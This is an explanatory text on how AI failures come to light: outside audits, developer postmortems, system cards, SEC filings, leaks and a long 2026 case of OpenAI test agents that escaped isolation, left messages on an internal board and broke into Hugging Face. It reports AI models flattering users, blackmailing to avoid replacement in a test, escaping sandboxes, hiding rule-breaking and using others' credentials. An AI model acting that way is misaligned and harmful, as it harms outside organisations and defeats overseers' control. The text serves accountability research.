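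Like journalists' tests, outside audits reveal almost nothing about what a company knew. The West Virginia engineers measured the emissions correctly but could not tell whether the cause was a fault or fraud. Auditors can learn more if they can inspect a company's procedures and documents. Raji and colleagues cite studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, in which companies paid more tax after auditors began to examine how they prepared their accounts. AI developers rarely have to allow such inspections. An auditor who sends a company the results can at least establish a date after which it cannot claim ignorance, which was 19 December 2017 for IBM, Microsoft and Face++.

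Evidence that audits lead to change is unusually good because auditors can repeat the test. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the Gender Shades follow-up and a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS had a weaker effect. Northpointe defended its product, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it. The court did cite the analysis, and it required that judges receive a written warning about the score's limitations, including doubts about its treatment of minority defendants.

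## Developers' own accounts of their failures

Volkswagen could have explained its cars' emissions at any time, but it first blamed technical problems. An AI developer also has information that outsiders cannot get, and it can choose what to disclose. The developer knows what it changed and when, holds the test results from before release, and can count how many conversations a fault affected.

### How to read a postmortem

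Software companies have long published postmortems of outages. When errors disrupted ChatGPT twice on 25 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a write-up with standard headings such as impact and root cause. The write-up gave the times to the minute but described the people affected only as "some users".

Behavioural failures are harder to describe because the system keeps running but gives bad answers. Seven questions help readers understand an account of such a failure.

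1. When did the failure begin? Compare the stated date with the earliest complaints. If people complained before that date, the company may have identified the wrong cause or only part of the problem.
2. Who noticed it? Look for the first internal warning as well as the first public complaint.
3. How many people did it affect? A percentage of requests, a percentage of users and a figure for the worst hour can differ enormously.
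4. What was the cause? The evidence is strongest if the company removed the suspected cause and the failure stopped, or put it back and the failure returned.
5. Why did the tests miss it? There may have been no suitable test, or the test may have been too weak. Someone may also have raised a concern that managers overruled, which is a decision rather than a gap in testing.
6. What did the company change? Separate finished repairs from promises. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses that news articles reported after AI incidents, and warn that an announced response may never have happened.
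7. What is missing? Compare the account with news reports, former employees' statements and court documents.

### OpenAI on GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, both after users had complained. In the first, a short post on 29 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison called this post "relatively thin" but compared the second, a longer post on 2 May, to a good outage postmortem.

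In its longer account, OpenAI explained how the update may have gone wrong. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to favor answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the new signal's effect.

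The account is more revealing about the decision to release the update, because it shows that OpenAI had a vague warning beforehand. The small number of users who tried the update liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery that could settle the matter. It released the update anyway, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

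OpenAI may have had a clearer warning about flattery than its own account suggests. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss flattery. Both statements could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

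Employees also said that users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. In its account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things such trials measure but omits this result, which gave the company a commercial reason to release the update.

The start and end of the failure are also less clear than OpenAI's dates suggest. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI returned to a late-March version, which it described as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was among those Altman had called too flattering.

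Neither account estimates how many people the flattery harmed. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but these cases were not limited to the April update.

### Anthropic on its models' degraded answers

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting poor answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the poor answers to three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in software that translates programs for Google's chips, and it sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

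Anthropic gave far better numbers than OpenAI did. The routing fault affected about 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August. After a routine change to how traffic was distributed, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

These figures are compatible because people send many requests. If 0.8 percent of requests went wrong at random, a user who sent 45 of them would have about a 30 percent chance of meeting the fault:

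1 − (1 − 0.008)⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30

The errors came in clusters because follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. A given number of errors therefore affected fewer people but disrupted each person's work more.

The company's first notices described a milder problem. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two resolved issues, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, and more of them from 29 August. Three days later, the company added that Opus 3 was also affected. The 16 percent figure came only with the postmortem, so a company's early statements about scale are best treated as provisional.

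Anthropic credited "detailed community reports" with helping it find the faults. According to passages quoted by Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, the company's tests had missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

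Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, including tests on the live service. The programmer Mike Hearn thought this missed a more basic problem. In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), he said there appeared to be no unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code.

### xAI on Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes on X. Users and journalists reported the posts before xAI explained them late on 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length.

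xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally brought back old instructions. They remained active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. The company also said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, which means Grok stayed online for at least three hours after xAI knew.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes. It identified several instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok repeat the extremist views of users in the same thread. It removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt.

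NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another instruction, which xAI had added over the preceding weekend and removed on 8 July. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company's explanation, as Engadget quotes it, omits this instruction. If the instruction contributed, the failure came partly from a deliberate change, not just from old code that came back by accident. Outsiders cannot tell how much each instruction mattered.

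Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That cannot be the whole explanation, because Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without prompting. *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's explanation "easily falsified". Ha also notes that xAI had blamed earlier incidents on unauthorised changes.

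Popchanovska and colleagues use a theory of crisis communication that distinguishes between denial (including blaming someone else), excuses, and attempts to rebuild trust, such as apologies. xAI apologised, while Musk partly blamed users. An apology may show that a company accepts responsibility, but it does not make the company's explanation of the cause more reliable. xAI did not say how many people saw the posts or how it had tested the update.

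### Newer accounts from 2026

On 23 April 2026 Anthropic explained another decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping causes:

- On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning that the model does before answering, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- From 26 March to 10 April a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The agent continued to work but increasingly forgot why it had made its choices.
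- From 16 to 20 April an instruction limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. Internal tests had found no problem over several weeks, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop in performance.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is true only if the promise covers the model itself and not the whole product. Its tests had shown that the March setting produced slightly less intelligent answers, and it chose the setting anyway for speed. It did tell users about the change in the product.

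InfoQ (2026) reports that one user's workaround improved the output, which gives the word-limit explanation some outside support. This is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Anthropic's test.

OpenAI published an account of a much less serious failure the same month. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 percent of all answers but 66.7 percent of the mentions. On these figures, a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other answer:

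(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI found that a reward signal for the Nerdy personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. The mentions had spread to answers without that personality, partly because later training reused text the models had written. OpenAI published this on 29 April. The day before, the researcher Ethan Mollick had drawn attention to an instruction about goblins in OpenAI's coding agent, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

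The table gives the start dates stated by the companies. Outsiders had noticed all five failures before the companies explained them.

| Failure | Stated start | Detailed account | Time between | Figure for its extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | 8 days | None |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 4 days | None |
| Claude's degraded answers | 5 August 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 43 days | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
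| Decline of Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 50 days | None |
| ChatGPT's goblins | November 2025 | 29 April 2026 | About 5 months | 175% rise in use of the word |

The companies explained the obvious failures within days. Anthropic took six or seven weeks to explain the two declines in Claude's quality, probably because each complaint could have been due to ordinary variation in the model's answers.

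### System cards and behaviour found before release

A system card can reveal a failure that no outsider has had a chance to see. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails indicating that a new AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair to stop the replacement, and did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

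The testers had designed the scenario to leave the model a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it tended to take milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. The 84 percent rate therefore applies only to one extreme situation and cannot be used to estimate how often the model would blackmail real users.

A month later, Anthropic gave a similar test to 16 models from several developers and found that models from OpenAI and Google also resorted to blackmail. A developer that publishes an alarming result may look worse than a competitor that never ran the test. If a system card does not mention a dangerous behaviour, the developer may not have looked for it.

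In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* mentions that the model had escaped its sandbox, a restricted environment for testing, and emailed a researcher. According to the system card, an early version was told during the test to try to escape and message the researcher, but it also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

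The same card reports that, in rare cases, early versions of the model broke a rule and apparently tried to hide it. Anthropic's researchers found activity associated with concealment inside the model during these episodes, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Outsiders could not have obtained this evidence from the model's answers. But researchers infer what a pattern of activity represents from the texts that trigger it, and they can be wrong.

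Developers also learn about failures from their own staff's use of unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. In August, it published a technical report on models that had broken into other organisations' systems during a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* summarises that report.

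### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Because companies can be liable for misleading statements, these filings may be more dependable than a blog post, but they may leave out a failure that seriously harms the public if it matters little to a large company's investors.

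To test how much companies disclose in their filings, Allmendinger and colleagues sorted their 9,001 AI incidents into 24 types of risk and classified the AI risks mentioned in 18,229 filings by 328 companies in the same way. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. In half of these (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.

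Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

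Disclosing a type of risk is much easier than admitting that a specific incident happened. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents, mainly because it had already warned investors about accidents involving driver assistance. Across all companies, almost half of the valid matches between incidents and disclosures relied on a general sentence about the company's AI.

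In their SEC filings, companies reported only 1.7 percent of the incidents, 27 in filings about current events and six in annual or quarterly reports. A failure that a company explained fully on its blog but left out of those filings would not count as reported. The study also excluded private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figure does not measure how often AI developers admit failures to the public.

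Two AI models did most of the classification. The main model coded every incident, and its coding closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, also found a low rate of reporting. For 1.3 percent of the incidents that study traced, it found filings that discussed the specific event.

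The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed in their filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But when companies disclosed the risk both before and after an incident, they left the wording unchanged or made only an uninformative change in 88 percent of cases.

Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can be illegal. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of user data as a possibility when it knew that misuse had occurred. Someone studying an AI company's filings should therefore check whether any risk described with "may" or "could" had already led to a known incident when the company filed.

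### Developers' accounts and the five tests

Postmortems are rarely the first public report of a failure. In the fraud study, companies disclosed about 30 percent of cases themselves, while outsiders were first to report all five of the AI cases in the table. Five chosen cases cannot provide a comparable rate, though, and they would exclude faults that a developer fixed before anyone complained. System cards are more often the first public report of a failure because they cover behaviour that the public has not yet encountered.

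A company's admission of a failure is strong evidence that it happened, since the company has little reason to invent it. The company's explanation is less trustworthy, especially if it attributes the failure to an accident and leaves out a decision. The ablations by xAI and Anthropic are better evidence than OpenAI's early guess about flattery, but outsiders need the original instructions and test results to check them.

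Developers are the best source on how common a failure is, if they choose to publish the numbers. After August 2025 OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. With 800 million users, that is 560,000 people. No outsider could have made this estimate. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

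The goblin account gives more detailed numbers than anything OpenAI published about the reach of GPT-4o's flattery. This doesn't necessarily mean that the company hid a figure, because counting a word is easier than recognising flattery. But a word count also carries little legal risk, whereas an estimate of how many people were harmed could help someone suing the company.

Developers sometimes reveal what they knew, as OpenAI did when it admitted overruling its testers. Employees gave a fuller account of that decision, which suggests that even a frank postmortem leaves out some of what the developer knew.

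Companies have usually fixed a failure by the time they explain it, but their promises to prevent another are harder to assess. xAI published Grok's system prompt after an incident in May 2025, and new instructions caused more trouble in July. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests in September 2025, yet in spring 2026 its tests again missed problems that users had noticed. The causes were different, so Anthropic may have kept its promise, but the improvements were not enough to catch the next failure before users did.

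## A case followed from start to finish: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

No single party had enough evidence to give a full account. The public record grew over more than two months, and several early versions turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

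### Hugging Face reports an unknown attacker

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It had informed law enforcement but did not know whose agents these were or which model they ran on.

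Hugging Face's monitoring software had flagged the intrusion, and its log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Any organisation that might face a similar attack should consider having such a model ready.

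The notice also listed what Hugging Face did not yet know, including whether the attack had affected customers' data. Publishing before it had those answers turned out to matter, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack.

### OpenAI recognises its own agents

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about an intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they warned Hugging Face on 20 July.

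Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. It had not publicly identified an attacker, and OpenAI had not linked the credentials to the breach. The connection became obvious when the two companies shared their information.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

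The announcement did not say when OpenAI noticed the problem. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not know about the problem until after the attack. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in Reuters' reporting without identifying them. OpenAI's own report later confirmed the main point. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July.

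### Filling in the dates

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published it three days later in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Drawing on this timeline, Fortune (2026) dated the attack to 9–13 July and reported that most of the agents' 17,600 actions had failed. OpenAI's later report puts the first access to Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so the start date depends partly on whether the preparations count as part of the attack.

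Hugging Face's logs could not show how the agents had got out of OpenAI's test or what they were trying to do. Delangue therefore asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, which record their reasoning and actions (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*).

The company also had to correct its timeline. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records later changes to the reported length of the attack, the description of the datasets and the account of third parties' involvement. A victim's logs are strong evidence, but the victim can still misread them at first.

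In late July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. On 5 August, its executives revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server. Fortune (2026) reported from the talk that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July, around the time of an earlier internal security incident.

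### What OpenAI's staff had seen

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dated that discovery more than a month earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

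The server failed late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July had not known about the message board or its significance, though other staff had seen it twice.

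Only OpenAI had this evidence, and no outside test could have produced it. Readers had to open the full report to find all of it. OpenAI's shorter summary mentions the May sighting, but its 16-entry timeline omits the 27 June alert and the decision to let the test continue.

OpenAI also let in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three of them worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and published their findings the same day, in Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In mid-August, after they pointed out that the earlier data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

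The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the investigators had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore independently supports the account of the agents' behaviour, but the public still has to rely on OpenAI's word about what its staff knew and decided.

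### Two accounts of 13 May

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). The investigators had not covered that period.

OpenAI's report already had a passage about that day. An agent needed a file for a training task, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and searched there using a user's access token that was already exposed online. This training run was allowed to use the internet, so the agent had not escaped from anything, but it was using somebody else's credential.

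Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had acted more aggressively. By his account, they took over two user accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map the network or test it for ways in, though they found no sign that it had succeeded.

OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had disclosed the 13 May event in its report. The report does give the date and describe the misuse of a token, but its passage about 13 May doesn't mention a second account or any files sent to Hugging Face. OpenAI may simply have missed the probing, since it did disclose another awkward event that month, when agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. The spokesman also said that OpenAI had privately notified Hugging Face of the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had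 flagged, which suggests that Hugging Face had not heard about it from OpenAI before.

Experts from the security company SentinelOne and the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed that the activity was consistent with OpenAI's agents. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching it in May could have prevented the attack in July. This is plausible but hard to show, since neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July incident. The sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June are better evidence of a missed chance, because both times OpenAI's staff saw what the agents were doing.

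### Why this failure became public

The failure surfaced because it harmed an outside organisation, Hugging Face, that kept logs and chose to publish. Hugging Face could see the intruders in its own systems, and it had users to warn. In the fraud study, by contrast, clients and competitors seldom exposed a case, probably because a company's false accounts leave few traces outside the company.

Events on Hugging Face's production systems became public within days, while those known mainly to OpenAI took one to three months. The probing in May took the longest to become public, although it also involved Hugging Face.

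| Event | Date | Made public | By whom | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days |
| Failure of OpenAI's internal server | 4 July | 5 August | OpenAI | 32 days |
| Alert after which the test continued | 27 June | 26 August | OpenAI | 60 days |
| Internal team sees the message board | About 26 May | 26 August | OpenAI | About 92 days |
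| Agent searches Hugging Face with an exposed token | 13 May | 26 August | OpenAI | 105 days |
| Agents probe Hugging Face from two accounts | 13 May | Mid-September | Wiedermann-Moeller | About 126 days |

An affected third party can expose a failure only if it notices the harm and can interpret it. On 4 September researchers published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, about some 18,000 posts that agents had left on a small German volunteer wiki. The researchers think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, and believe OpenAI discovered the posts and kept quiet. In another case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of their agents' activity on RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective found it.

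The founders of a start-up called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found a list of public web links that contained pieces of the programs used against Hugging Face. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the founders and others reassembled more than 80,000 of these programs. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such links but not that this list existed, although it had been open to anyone for over two months. The researchers notified OpenAI and Hugging Face and removed credentials and personal data before publishing.

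If the July incident had stayed within OpenAI, no law in California would have forced the company to make it public. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, which covers only a limited set of incidents outside testing. Even a report might not have helped the public much, because people cannot obtain the contents of such reports through public-records requests (CalMatters, 2025).

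If the incident had been contained, it would probably have emerged later and in less detail, if at all. The takeover of the internal server was serious enough for OpenAI to take the server offline, but the company said nothing publicly for a month, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had forced it to explain itself. A contained incident might still have become public, because OpenAI sometimes publishes internal failures, as it did in July with a model built for long tasks, and Reuters had sources who were willing to talk. Hugging Face published on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it had to decide whether to disclose the attack.

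### The parties and the five tests

| Party | Surfaced it first? | Established it as fact? | Showed how common it was? | Showed what OpenAI knew? | Led to a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, the break-in | Yes, from its logs | No, it counted actions in one attack | No | Yes, in its own security |
| OpenAI | Yes, its responsibility and earlier internal events | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
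| METR and Redwood Research | No | Yes, the agents' behaviour | Only within this incident | No | Unclear |
| Independent researchers | Yes, the probing in May and other incidents | Largely | No | Very little | OpenAI notified Hugging Face |
| California's officials | No | No | No | Not so far | Not so far |

The answers to the third test are the weakest. The figures of 1,200 and 700 describe the scale of this incident, not how common such behaviour is. OpenAI published charts showing that unauthorised communication rose during one training run. It also reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. These findings help explain when agents misbehave, but they do not give a rate for OpenAI's work as a whole.

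The evidence that the incident led to change is unusually direct. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It later cited both the incident and the growing abilities of its next model as reasons for stricter isolation and monitoring. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company also slowed its most advanced development work, and that more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks.

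The largest remaining gap is what OpenAI's managers knew before July. The company admits that it could have acted sooner on some early signals, but it has not explained why the team that saw the message board in May did not get word to the people handling the July incident. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", and that California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

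## Employees and leaked documents

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that 20 Democratic members of Congress sent to Altman on 29 October 2026. The letter cites the New York Times.

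If the account is accurate, it reveals some of what OpenAI's managers knew before July, which no outside test could have shown. But the only public evidence is the employees' account, which a newspaper reported and politicians then repeated. A copy of the executives' reply would be much stronger evidence. Insiders at AI companies have more often given warnings like this one than handed over documents.

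### The choices an insider faces

An insider first has to work out whether the matter breaks a law, because most legal protection depends on it. California's general whistleblower law bars employers from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Even if a danger is legal in itself, a company that misleads investors about it may be breaking securities law. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or breaking their own published safety rules.

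An employee then has to choose whom to tell. The table shows how this choice affects an employee of a large AI developer in California. It is based on *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. "Safety staff" means employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

| Whom the employee tells | The matter breaks a law | The matter is dangerous but legal |
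|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Protected | Protected only for safety staff reporting a catastrophic risk |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected only for safety staff reporting a catastrophic risk |
| An outside safety group, such as METR | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |
| A journalist or the public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

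A manager can fix a problem fastest but may be part of it. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the board every quarter. The company may still try to work out who that was.

A regulator can demand documents that the employee could not take. The public may still hear nothing, because California's SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests. A journalist can publish within days, but sources who go to the press have the least legal protection. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to a newspaper.

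Taking documents makes a claim much easier to prove, but it may break a confidentiality agreement and give the company a lawful reason to dismiss the employee. A 2016 US law blocks trade-secret claims against people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover giving the secret to a reporter, or reporting a danger that breaks no law. An insider should therefore see an independent lawyer before copying anything, and should not take customers' data or model weights. An employee who takes nothing can still note the titles and dates of important documents and who wrote them, so that a regulator or court can later ask for them by name.

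The employee's last choice is whether to be named. In the fraud study, most employees whose names became known suffered for it at work. But staying anonymous is difficult if the company records who opens each file. Suppose it has 2,000 employees, a newspaper quotes three documents, and 100 employees had opened each one. If those readers were a random mix of staff, the expected number who opened all three by chance would be 0.25 (2,000 × 0.05³). The source would probably be the only person who had opened them all. Close colleagues tend to read the same files, which makes the source harder to identify, but a company can easily question a team of ten.

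### How reporters check a leak

A reporter who receives a document should ask how the source got it and whether the source's job would have given them access to it. An original file is better than a screenshot because it may record who created it and when. The reporter can then check names, dates and project titles against other sources, and look for a second person who has seen the document. Finally, the reporter should describe specific passages to the company and ask whether they are genuine.

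AI has made forgery easier. In January 2026, someone claiming to work for a food-delivery company accused it of exploiting its drivers in a popular Reddit post. The poster sent Casey Newton of Platformer a photograph of a staff badge and an 18-page document that was supposedly internal. Google's detection tool found a watermark in the photograph showing that Google's AI had generated or edited it, and Newton exposed the hoax.

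Checking whether a leaked document is genuine can expose its source. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it, and official records showed that only six people had. One of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site, and she went to prison. Reporters can reduce this risk by describing a document to the company instead of sending a copy.

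A genuine document can also mislead. It may be a draft, one employee's opinion or a rule that nobody followed, so the reporter needs to find out who approved it and whether anyone acted on it.

### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them that September without naming her. She also complained to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors. Most of the harms in the documents were legal, but misleading investors is illegal, and whistleblowers who report to the SEC have legal protection. She revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

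Outsiders could already see that some celebrities' rule-breaking posts stayed online. The documents showed that this was partly due to a programme called XCheck, which gave at least 5.8 million users special treatment in 2020. An internal review had called the practice "not publicly defensible". Yet Facebook had told its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. Outside testing might have revealed the unequal treatment, but not the internal review.

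One of the most quoted findings, from an internal Facebook slide, was that Instagram made body-image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. If half of all teenage girls had them, the share of all teenage girls affected would be one in six. The figure was also based on the girls' own beliefs about Instagram's effect, which are weak evidence of cause. The slide still proves that Facebook's researchers had told colleagues about a possible harm.

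On 27 September 2021 Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. The leak was probably not the only reason, since 44 attorneys general had asked the company in May to drop the plan. In October 2023 dozens of states sued the company over harm to young users.

### Leaked documents from Meta and OpenAI

In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

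The Wall Street Journal's tests of the chatbots four months earlier could not rule out a weak filter as the cause. The leaked rules supported the newspaper's sources inside Meta, who had described a deliberate decision. The rules didn't show what part Zuckerberg played or how often the chatbots had such conversations with real children.

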